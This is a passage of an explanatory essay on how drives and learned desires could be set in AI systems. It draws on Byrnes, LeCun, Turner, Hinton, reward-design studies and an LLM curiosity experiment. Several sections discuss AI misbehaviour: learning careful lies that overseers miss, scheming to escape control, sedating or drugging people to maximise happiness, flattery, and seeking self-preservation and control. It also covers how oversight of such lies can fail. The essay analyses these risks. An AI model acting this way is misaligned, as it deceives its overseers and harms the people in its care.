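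However, the prompt doesn't explain everything. All six models were given the same prompt, yet GPT-5 always made something and Opus always philosophised, so the difference must come mainly from the models. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most likely source of the behaviour. Each model's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the randomness of the outputs very low, which makes repeated runs more alike. With only three runs per model, it would also be easy to miss a habit that appears in one run out of five.

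None of the models requested more abilities, complained about their tools or tried to keep running after the session ended. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any capable agent will start to protect itself, since the models had no tools for acting outside the experiment and the runs were short. A better test of whether they have motives of their own would remove the words about exploring from the prompt and let a model end the session at any time. If it kept working anyway, the prompt would be a much less likely explanation for its behavior.

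### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, also gives the player no stated goal or instructions. The player has to work out from experience what the controls do and how to win. When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. A plausible explanation at the time was that the models lacked something like curiosity.

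By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. So within eight months, ordinary development had supplied whatever the models lacked in March. That may have been skill at working out rules or a habit of exploring acquired in training, but the scores don't show which.

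The model was the same, so the gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the setup. Crediting the model alone with the whole system's performance can therefore be misleading. A game without instructions still gives the player a purpose. It has a way to win, the software keeps prompting the model for the next move, and a model trained on text about thousands of games can guess that it is supposed to win. Finding out what a game rewards is an impressive ability, but it is different from having any motivation outside the game.

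### A controller that nobody rewards

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) took the opposite approach and studied a controller far too simple to reason. "Id" is Freud's term for the part of the mind that contains the instincts. The controller used only 20 adjustable numbers to turn readings from a few sensors into pushes on a simulated body, a little like a bacterium in a dish. The controller received no reward and no instruction to look for food.

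Food affected only how long a controller lasted. Each controller had a clock that ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it ran out, a slightly altered copy of a controller that was still running took over the body. Suppose half of all new controllers stayed near food and half stayed away from it. Those near food would last twenty times as long, so at any moment they would make up 20/21, or about 95%, of the controllers available for copying. Within a few generations, nearly every controller would stay near food.

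Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lines of controllers at once and measured the share of time they spent in the food region. That share was 0.034 at the start and 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 after 100 lifetimes in three separate runs. The best controller that ignored its sensors and always pushed in one direction scored 0.405, and one that Shkolnikov designed by hand scored 0.674. The evolved controllers did much worse when Shkolnikov cut off the signal from the food, so they were using it.

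In an earlier version, a separate and rather crude guidance program already pushed the body towards the food, and Shkolnikov expected the controllers to learn to steer the rest of the way. Instead they learned to push steadily backwards. This kept the body too slow to turn, and the two pushes together left it resting just inside the food region. Steering by the sensors would have worked better, but the backward push was easier to find. Tricks like this are familiar from AI systems trained with rewards, but this one appeared without any reward signal.

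In the experiment, outcomes were ranked by the rules of the simulated world, not by the controller. Shkolnikov acknowledges that lasting longer acts as a criterion of fitness for the whole population, and the designer chose to make food slow the clock but could have chosen warmth or darkness. The experiment therefore does not show that behaviour can acquire a direction without anything to rank outcomes. It does show that a controller can behave as if it wants food without receiving any signal that food is good. But it involved one kind of body, one kind of food and three runs, and the proposed combination of such a drive with a language model remains untested.

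A later part of the experiment can be compared with the salt-deprived rats. The dish contained two sources, each with its own signal, and only one was food. After the controllers had learned to approach the food, Shkolnikov made the *other* source the food. Populations that could no longer change spent 43.3%, 17.3% and 19.8% of their time near the new food. Those that went on evolving reached 80.2%, 54.0% and 71.5%, but they needed new generations of controllers.

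The rats changed their behaviour the first time they saw the lever after their bodily state changed, because they had stored what the lever signalled separately from how good that outcome was. The controller uses the same 20 numbers to detect the food and to move the body towards it, and no part of them represents which source is food. Its knowledge can't be separated from its motivation, because it has no knowledge that it could use for anything other than moving towards food.

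## How far drives should change with experience

The salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour overnight, while Shkolnikov's controllers took generations. Someone who says that experience gradually adjusts a drive could mean either timescale, or one in between.

For example, a nurse buys a cheese roll at a station kiosk after every night shift. Her blood sugar falls during the shift, which makes the roll more attractive, and eating it reverses this change in her bodily state within the hour. Over a few weeks she also comes to look forward to this particular kiosk, a learned desire that she would gradually lose if the rolls got worse. The drive is the innate rule that makes low blood sugar unpleasant, and it will probably work in much the same way when she retires.

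Drives may change somewhat with experience. Byrnes allows for narrow changes, such as the running tally that makes a mouse more aggressive after it wins fights. Ainslie (2024) goes further, arguing that the reward process is more plastic than people generally recognise. Addiction is hard to classify. A smoker's body comes to need nicotine, and going without it feels bad in much the same way as hunger. This looks more like a new drive than a new desire, although it works through mechanisms the smoker was born with.

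### How a desire forms and fades

Suppose a neighbour starts leaving fish at the back door every evening, and a cat finds it. The cat's interest in the door grows as the clerk's interest in the bakery did, by a rule that fits on one line:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, and α is the learning rate, the share of the error that the learner corrects each time. The fish has a reward value of 10, α is 0.4, and the cat at first expects nothing from the door. After four evenings the neighbour goes on holiday.

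| Evening | Expected | Received | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 10 | 3.6 | 7.84 |
| 4 | 7.84 | 10 | 2.16 | 8.70 |
| 5 | 8.70 | 0 | −8.70 | 5.22 |
| 6 | 5.22 | 0 | −5.22 | 3.13 |
| 7 | 3.13 | 0 | −3.13 | 1.88 |

The cat's desire for the door grows fastest on the first evening with fish and shrinks fastest on the first evening without it, because the cat's expectations are most wrong on those evenings. By the end of the week, the cat has little desire for the door again. It still likes fish as much as before, because a fish would still score 10.

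Earlier cues gain value too, as the street corner did for the clerk. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses Q-learning, a common method that adds to the reward the value of the best next step, counted slightly less because it comes later. If that value is counted at 0.99 of its full amount, and the cat passes through a garden gate on the fifth evening, the gate's value rises from 0 to 0.4 × 0.99 × 8.70, or about 3.4, so the cat now has some interest in the gate.

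A cat may also stop visiting the door because it is full, not because it has unlearned the habit. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses an older experiment that separates the two causes. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for half the animals and the same amount into the stomach through a tube for the others.

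Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink learned to peck the yellow key, then pecked it less and less, although it still worked. Keramati and Gutkin explain that these animals unlearned the green key but pecked the yellow one less only because their thirst faded. If so, they should go straight back to the yellow key the next time they are thirsty. The animals with the tube never learned to peck the yellow key, even though it would have met their need. A need therefore isn't enough to teach an animal what satisfies it, because the animal also has to sense the water arriving.

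### What a meal is worth

Keramati and Gutkin combine learning with bodily need in a theory called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. A homeostatic drive keeps a quantity, such as body temperature, near a set point, so that both too little and too much are bad. Their theory measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the present level of something the body regulates, and each s is its set point. The numbers n and m control how quickly discomfort grows. The theory fits what animals do only if n is larger than m and both are above 1. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces D.

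Suppose energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, and a meal adds 4. With n = 4 and m = 2, D is the square of the distance from the set point.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth 48 to someone who is very hungry and nothing to someone who is nearly full, because it leaves the nearly full person as far above the set point as they were below it. To someone who is already full, it is a punishment. The drive is the same in every row, and the diner hasn't learned anything.

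A meal's value also depends on other needs. Suppose the diner with an energy of 6 is also very thirsty, with water at 8 below its set point. D is then about 66 before the meal and 64 after it, so a meal that was worth 16 is now worth only 2. The theory uses this effect to explain why people don't play chess on an empty stomach. It also explains caution. A very hungry animal gets 48 from a guaranteed meal, but an average of only 32 from a coin toss between a double meal, worth 64, and nothing.

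Such a learner would not benefit from starving itself in order to enjoy eating, provided it discounts future rewards. If its energy falls from 10 to 6, it loses 16 units of reward, and the meal that follows only earns the 16 back. If later rewards count for, say, 0.9 of their value, the learner ends up 1.6 worse off. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that a learner that discounts future rewards and maximises their total will also minimise its total discounted distance from the set points. Without discounting, it would be indifferent between going straight to the set point and taking a route that nearly killed it.

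A fixed drive can still produce behaviour that anticipates a need. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience theory can't account for this, because in that theory the body's present state scales the attraction of a cue, and the body is still at its normal temperature when the cue appears.

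The theory's weak point is that an animal has to estimate a meal's benefit from taste and smell before digesting it, which would explain why saccharin is attractive despite providing no energy. Keramati and Gutkin represent very fatty or sugary food by adding to its reward a bonus that doesn't depend on need. If the bonus in the example above were 20, the full diner's meal would score 4 instead of −16, and the diner would keep eating. In their simulations, agents with access to such food settled above their set point. So an unchanged drive can become harmful when the food supply changes.

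### Where good drives come from

If experience within one life barely alters the drives, something else must have set them. Ackley and Littman (1991) built an early computer model of how evolution could do this. Each creature in their model inherits two neural networks. An action network turns what the creature senses into behaviour, and its inherited weights are the creature's innate habits. Because death comes too late to teach the creature anything, it also inherits an evaluation network, which turns what it senses into a single number for how good the situation is. The creature learns to act in ways that raise this number, but it passes on only the weights it inherited.

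In such a world, a creature that rated the company of predators highly would become very good at finding them and would leave few descendants. Selection can therefore improve the evaluator without anyone writing it by hand. Singh and colleagues point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluator is closer to a learned value function, which rates situations by the rewards they are expected to lead to, than to a basic reward.

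Singh and colleagues looked for the best basic reward instead. Their simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one life to the next. Its fitness is the number of times it eats, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again about ten steps after a drink, on average. The animal learns by Q-learning from a reward that depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards, each over lives of 75,000 steps.

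One might expect a reward for eating to be best, since eating is all that counts. Many others beat it. The best was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the animal is hungry, which is nearly always, being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because animals penalized too heavily for thirst stayed hydrated but ate too little.

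A second experiment produced something like play. The animal could open two boxes. A closed box always held food, which escaped once the box was opened unless the animal ate it on the next step. In one version, though, no food appeared for the first half of the animal's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry. Animals with this reward spent their early lives opening boxes for no benefit, and when food arrived they immediately began eating at nearly their full rate. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

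This is good evidence for Byrnes's side of the argument with Cannell, because a small, specific reward helped a learner that could in principle have managed without it. It also suggests that the reward should include only what is true in every life, with the rest left to learning. Water mattered in every life, but the animal had to learn where it was because its location varied. By this standard, a drive should change only when something that used to be true everywhere stops being true, as happened when sugar became cheap.

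This result depends on the learner, however. Q-learning doesn't plan, and an animal that could reason from "thirsty animals can't eat" to "find water" would have less use for a dislike of thirst. For a capable planner, the extra reward may be dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the rewards people give to AI often mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. A system that pursues the means hard enough will sacrifice the end, much as the animals with the strongest dislike of thirst went without food.

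### Fixed costs and a trained critic

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a design in which the drives stay fixed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hard-wired *intrinsic cost* that measures the machine's immediate discomfort, such as damage to its body or the breaking of a built-in rule. A trainable *critic* predicts how large this cost will be later, and the machine chooses actions that keep the total low over the long run. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) adds that the trainable part can also set subgoals.

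For example, a warehouse robot might have an intrinsic cost of 50 for a collision. The critic learns from experience that one in ten trips across the wet floor by the loading bay ends in a collision, so it predicts a cost of 5 for that route. The robot therefore takes a detour if the extra energy has a cost of only 2. If someone puts down rubber mats and the collision rate falls to one in a hundred, the critic learns to predict a cost of 0.5, and the robot goes straight across, even though the intrinsic cost of a collision is still 50.

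In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes LeCun as saying that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or outside changes, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This is a sensible precaution against a machine that learns to find collisions pleasant. But it requires the designers to get the cost right at the start, and a rule about collisions is much easier to write than a rule about treating people well. A hard-wired rule about people would have to rely on either simple detectors, which miss a great deal, or concepts the machine has learned. Learned concepts keep changing, so the rule's meaning could shift even if nobody edited it.

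### Reward as evidence

Another approach leaves the machine uncertain about its goal. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the machine treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a paved yard and gives it a reward of −1 for every minute a delivery takes. On its first real job, the robot could earn a higher reward by driving through a flower bed, which would save three minutes. The designer would have written the same reward whether or not they cared about flowers, because the yard had no flower beds. If the robot starts with a 50% chance that crushing flowers is as bad as a 20-minute delay and a 50% chance that it is harmless, the expected harm is equivalent to a 10-minute delay. That outweighs the three minutes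 saved, so the robot should go round or ask.

If the yard had contained flower beds, their omission from the reward would be stronger evidence that the designer doesn't care about them. Suppose a designer who doesn't care about flowers would leave them out 90% of the time, and one who does care would forget them 10% of the time. The probability that this designer cares then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the expected loss falls to 2. The short cut is now worth taking, even though the written reward is the same as it was without the flower beds.

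*Assistance games*, from some of the same researchers, extend this to everything a person does. The person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine keeps learning about it from the person's choices, corrections and answers. De Font Reaulx applies a similar idea to minds in general, treating rewards as observations of a hidden value that a learner is trying to estimate. One advantage is that the learner can change what it wants faster. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less at once, whereas a learner that relied on prediction errors would first have to eat several doughnuts and regret them.

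In these designs, the machine's idea of what is good can change a great deal, while its basic aim, to do what the person wants, stays fixed. The designs still need something built in, but they move it into the assumptions that connect what people do with what they want. If the machine wrongly assumes that designers never forget anything, it will read too much into what they don't mention, and more evidence of the same kind will make it more confident in its mistake.

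### What reward does to a learner

Both LeCun's design and reward uncertainty treat reward as an exact or approximate description of a goal. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), thinks this is usually a mistake. When engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, they strengthen the processes that were active in it just before the reward, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it in a bin. They don't tell the robot that tidy rooms are worth a certain number of points. On this view, the trained robot wants something related to rubbish, but it need not want the reward or know that there was one.

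People often behave as Turner's argument suggests. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking would presumably activate his brain's reward system, which would be a reason to smoke if reward were his goal. But because he has never smoked, his brain hasn't learned to want cigarettes, and the desires he does have give him reason not to start.

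Turner's claim has limits. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a dispute in which another writer, Gwern, argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do make reward the target. A program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward optimizes for reward fairly directly. A language model is a different kind of exception because it learns about reward from text before it receives any. Reward training could then strengthen thoughts about getting a high score along with thoughts about doing the task.

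The dispute affects how far engineers should let desires change. If reward only shapes desires, they could use an imperfect reward for a while, get roughly the desires they hoped for, and stop. If continued training pulls desires ever closer to the reward itself, they would have to stop before those desires got too close to it.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes discusses this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A home-care robot, for example, might be rewarded according to how much its client smiles. At first it finds that hot meals and conversation bring smiles, and it comes to want to provide them. If its desires keep changing to fit the reward, it may eventually discover that flattery or sedatives bring even more smiles. Byrnes's own example is an AI that kidnaps people's families to make them give it good ratings. In both cases the learning process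 is working correctly, fitting the machine's desires more and more accurately to the reward, including the reward's mistakes.

Engineers could freeze the robot's desires while it still wants to cook. It would still learn facts, such as whether the shop had moved. But suppose one of its frozen desires is to serve the client's favourite pudding, and the client develops diabetes. However much the robot learns about sugar, it will have no reason to stop serving the pudding unless it also wants the client to be healthy.

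Byrnes thinks this problem is worst for broad ideas such as helping people, which are loose bundles of associations that can conflict in a new situation. For example, a person might not be sure whether it is helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, but they can imagine the case from several angles and notice how each one feels. A machine with frozen desires and no human-like social instincts has no comparable way to decide. It might settle on an answer more or less at random, or stop caring. Its desires would also depend on when they were frozen, since a robot frozen in its third week might want quite different things from one frozen in its sixth.

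A reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they must have learned somewhere, and that much human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. This is a fair challenge to the claim that only innate social feelings could guide such reasoning. Byrnes answered a similar point by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that sound strange may not be new to a language model.

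Choosing the right moment to stop may not be possible either. A machine that people scold for misleading them could learn "don't mislead people" or "don't get caught misleading people". Byrnes suspects that it would first learn not to get caught, because getting caught leads directly to the scolding. In that case, there would be no early stage when its desires were right.

He is more hopeful about pausing some changes and allowing others. On his account, human compassion already works this way. A brain circuit learns what people are like while real faces and voices are present. When nobody is there, it still responds to thoughts about people but stops learning. Otherwise, everyone who got away with betraying an absent friend would care a little less about absent friends afterwards. Phobias show how this mechanism can go wrong. If just thinking about a spider sets off alarm, the alarm seems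 to reinforce itself, and encounters with thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it.

Byrnes still stands by this account, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) he writes that he had wrongly associated pausing with kindness. Pausing on its own produces things like phobias and excessive caution. Kindness requires a reward that depends on the right thing to begin with, such as the belief that somebody else is happy.

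### Two dilemmas

The July essay presents the remaining difficulty as two dilemmas. One concerns gut reactions, the machine's immediate sense that something is good, bad or dishonest, which it learns from some source of correct answers. If it keeps learning from that source, new technology will eventually create situations in which the source's answers are no longer what its designers meant, and the machine will learn the errors. If it stops learning from the source, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they once did.

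The other dilemma is about *value drift*, the gradual change in what a mind cares about. If designers lock in no values, not even that torture is bad, nobody can predict the machine's values after decades of new discoveries. If they lock some in, they rule out moral progress. They also make the machine brittle, because a value stated in today's concepts may make little sense in tomorrow's.

Byrnes finds all four options hard to accept. He would reject a plan because it let values drift, then reject the alternative because it locked them in, and conclude that the problem had no solution. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human societies would face the same dilemmas even if AI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the machine keep updating its reactions, as people do, and leave its values unlocked. He hopes that a machine with some foresight would protect the values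 it cared about most, as he protects his own by not smoking. He also suggests delaying the problem by having an AI think about how the world should handle more powerful AI before anyone uses AI to transform the world. But he admits that thinking hard about philosophy can upset a mind's concepts even without new technology.

Foresight would help a machine keep good values only if its values are already good when it becomes able to protect them, since it would protect bad ones just as carefully. People's desires change throughout their lives, but their drives stay nearly the same, and they share those drives with almost everyone around them. Someone whose desires have changed a great deal can still be hurt by loneliness or moved by a crying child. The comparison with people therefore supports letting desires change while drives stay fixed, which is what LeCun proposes, though with very different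 drives. It doesn't support changing both at once, as an AI company does when it rewrites the reward for a system it is still training.

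## Which drives to build in

If an AI's drives stay fixed while its desires change, its designers need to choose good drives at the start. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that researchers have barely studied that choice. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward function is a small piece of code with an enormous effect. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and if someone swapped the signs, it would become superhumanly good at losing.

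The rules of a board game define winning, but nobody has a comparable rule that defines treating people well. Byrnes therefore starts with humans, who are sometimes kind, and asks which innate rewards make them kind.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks two rewards matter most. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. He thinks the same brain circuit produces *approval reward* when the friend is thinking about you. Approval reward makes people want their friends and idols to like them, and it works even when they are alone. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little pleasure from putting on a pair. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

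Byrnes thinks the circuit works in reverse for enemies, so their suffering feels good. An engineer could leave out this spite by fixing the AI's setting at "friend". An AI without spite could still stand up to a bully, out of sympathy for the victim. But Byrnes thinks people read each other's feelings partly by briefly sharing them, so an AI with no spite might misread spiteful people.

Both rewards have to respond to thoughts as well as sights. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* that if the brain punished only the sight of a large spider, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes while the spider was still beside them. Similarly, sympathy has to respond to the belief that a friend in another city is unhappy.

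A powerful AI with sympathy reward but no approval reward would probably be dangerous. Suppose such an AI runs a care home where residents get 6 units of pleasure a day from gardening and playing cards, but would get 9 from being permanently drugged. With only sympathy reward, the AI would drug everybody. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence strapping people to tables with heroin drips, and he thinks the same drive once gave people a motive to lobotomise the unhappy.

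A drive for approval would discourage the AI from drugging the residents, because they would hate it for doing so. If their disapproval counts for −5 and their approval of an ordinary day for +1, the drug scores 9 − 5 = 4 and the ordinary day 6 + 1 = 7. Byrnes thinks the drive for approval usually outweighs the competing drive in people, which is why few of them want to force happiness on anyone.

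Sympathy can also fail to produce help. Someone upset by another person's suffering can relieve the feeling by helping or by looking away. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. An AI with the same reward would have the same temptations, and people could manipulate it by pretending to suffer.

### Pride in honesty

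Byrnes thinks that wanting approval often leads to flattery, but that it can also lead to pride, which is harder to satisfy by cheating. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a man called Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex has to consider the plan before carrying it out, and when he does, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, even if he is sure it would work.

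If Alex stands for an AI and Hugh for its supervisor, the AI would reject plans to deceive the supervisor because it judges those plans by the supervisor's present standards. The admired figure need not be alive or real. Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving of them.

One reader objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge whose opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was offering an example of how a mind can work, not a plan. Another reader asked what would happen if many copies of an AI came to want one another's approval instead of people's. Byrnes partly answers this in his July 2026 essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he suggests that engineers could control whose approval the AI wants by using software that recognises particular people.

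An AI that wants approval might take pride in almost anything, so Byrnes asks how it would come to take pride in honesty. He gives the example of Bob, who might be proud of being a wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine, came to admire others who love it, and feels proud to be like them. Byrnes prefers the second route. An AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. An AI that started from a supervisor's approval would more easily learn to *seem* honest, because the supervisor reacts to how honest it appears.

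Byrnes would ask this AI to work out how the world should handle more powerful AI, and to tell people the answer even if they disliked it. He calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail. The plan needs the AI's love of understanding to lead to pride in sharing what it understands, which depends on an interaction between thoughts that he can't yet explain in detail. He bases much of the plan on his own temperament, and he admits that someone who knew nothing about people would never propose such a roundabout design.

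Building it would also require code that detects when the AI is thinking about a human emotion, which is the problem of linking a fixed rule to a learned concept. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video and then searching its network for the right concepts. Video could train sympathy, but training approval would require the AI to talk to people, because people on a screen don't react to it.

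The evidence from humans is indirect, and the circuit behind both rewards is Byrnes's hypothesis. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the common view that people inherit mental machinery specialised for social rules, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution instead. Her account need not conflict with Byrnes's, since a general liking for approval isn't specialised for rules. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have rewarded and punished behaviour since early in human history, helping to pass on norms. If so, a fairly simple drive could support very different moral codes, including bad ones, and an AI with approval reward would need to be around people with good values.

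### Three worries about copying people

Byrnes spends much of the July essay on ways these drives could fail in an AI far more powerful than people. For example, the AI might care about the wrong things. Human sympathy seems to start from faces, voices, movement and soft touch. It reliably extends to relatives and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. Slave owners felt too little for other human beings, and a child may feel too much for a teddy bear. An AI could make either mistake on a much larger scale.

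Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to people specifically and let it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. That would simplify the engineering but also settle a moral question. People mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them, so an AI that cared about animals only on people's behalf might do little for animals when people would have to give something up.

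Another worry is that good conduct depends on the chance of being caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out. A superintelligence might plan lies that nobody could ever discover, so it would have no such scene to picture. But Byrnes notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he really fears failing to be honest and correct, which he takes pride in being. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

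Introspection and the example of one politician are weak evidence, especially since Lee still depended on other people's cooperation. Byrnes himself makes the modest claim that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up in the right way.

Byrnes also considers whether an AI's desires about outcomes would eventually override its other desires. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might shift those norms over the years until people accepted the drugs, perhaps without intending to. He answers that an AI with enough foresight to plan such a change would also notice that it was manipulating people, and its pride would count against continuing.

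Byrnes adds that the balance depends on how strong sympathy is. In the care home, doubling the weight on pleasure gives the drug and the ordinary day the same score (18 − 5 = 13 and 12 + 1 = 13). Tripling it puts the drug ahead, 22 to 19. If sympathy is extremely strong, the AI forces bliss on everyone, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between should work. This is plausible, but nobody knows where the range lies, and it could change. If the AI found a drug that gave 20 units of pleasure, drugging everyone would score higher even at the original weight.

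### What behaviour-only rewards teach

Engineers usually reward an AI for what it visibly does or brings about. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviourist". In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they will eventually produce an AI that acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. Such rewards can penalize only the lies that somebody detects.

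Suppose an AI earns 5 points for a lie but loses 10 if its overseers notice. They notice 90% of clumsy lies, so a clumsy lie earns 5 − 9 = −4 points on average. They notice only 10% of careful lies, so a careful lie earns 5 − 1 = 4 points on average. Training on these rewards discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones.

Engineers could set traps, such as a fake chance to steal money, and punish the AI for falling for them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the AI wants. A prisoner whom guards have repeatedly punished for trying to escape learns which attempts fail, but will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open and the guards gone. Byrnes also doesn't expect the AI to settle on honesty just because it is the simpler rule. Programs can already learn to avoid the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when the ghosts turn blue, so a more capable program could learn to avoid lying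 except when nobody would notice.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that behaviour is a poor guide to motives. An AI that wants reward for its own sake, an AI with a set of useful habits, and an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all act in ways that training rewards.

A reader replied that the overseers only have to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The reader suggested that an honest person could oversee the first AI, and each AI that proved trustworthy could help oversee the next. The reader also complained that Byrnes gives the deceptive AI perfect abilities and its overseers all the weaknesses. Byrnes revised the essay and accepted that AI assistants might stop a system from sliding very far towards deception. He still thinks that every lie they miss would teach the system that it benefits from undetected lies.

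The example partly supports the reader. If better overseers noticed 60% of careful lies, a careful lie would earn 5 − 6 = −1, and training would discourage it. Behaviour-only rewards are therefore dangerous when an AI gets better at hiding things faster than its overseers get better at finding them. That could well happen, but Byrnes hasn't shown that it must.

He thinks human social drives avoid the problem because they respond to thoughts. To show this, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of bargains that nobody else would ever find out about. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien. By the tenth day, he can get his wife a bubble tea by destroying a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse that offer because the thought of the aliens' deaths is itself unpleasant.

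Looking inside the AI isn't enough by itself, though. A curiosity drive also rewards something internal, and Byrnes thinks it makes an AI harder to control. Another reader pointed out that an AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it might learn to fake honest behaviour, and Byrnes partly agreed.

### Machine mothers and obedient machines

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the simpler suggestion of giving AI "maternal instincts". Harrison Dupré reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and doubts that people could dominate it. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother.

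ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes how Hinton developed the idea at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. A mother woken by her baby may want to go back to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton thinks that, for the same reason, an AI that could rewrite its own code should protect its concern for people. This part of the proposal makes sense and resembles Byrnes's decision never to start smoking, but it only explains how a drive might last once an AI has it.

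Harrison Dupré objects that many mothers don't bond with their babies at once and that the bond often takes time to learn. This is a good objection to an instinct that switches on fully formed at birth, but less of a problem for an innate signal that guides learning, like the one that may teach a gosling to follow its mother. Hinton also acknowledged that social pressure helps make mothers care for their children. That may be a bigger problem for him, because people could put little pressure on a superintelligence. Byrnes has much the same worry about the chance of being caught.

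Hinton doesn't specify what would count as a cry. A baby's needs are few, and its parents can usually agree on them, but adults want incompatible things and often object to help. Parents also overrule children for the children's own good. In a slide from a Toronto talk, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton wrote that AI should want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential". That leaves the AI to judge what their potential is. If the drive rewarded the AI for stopping the crying, it could also earn the reward by sedating people.

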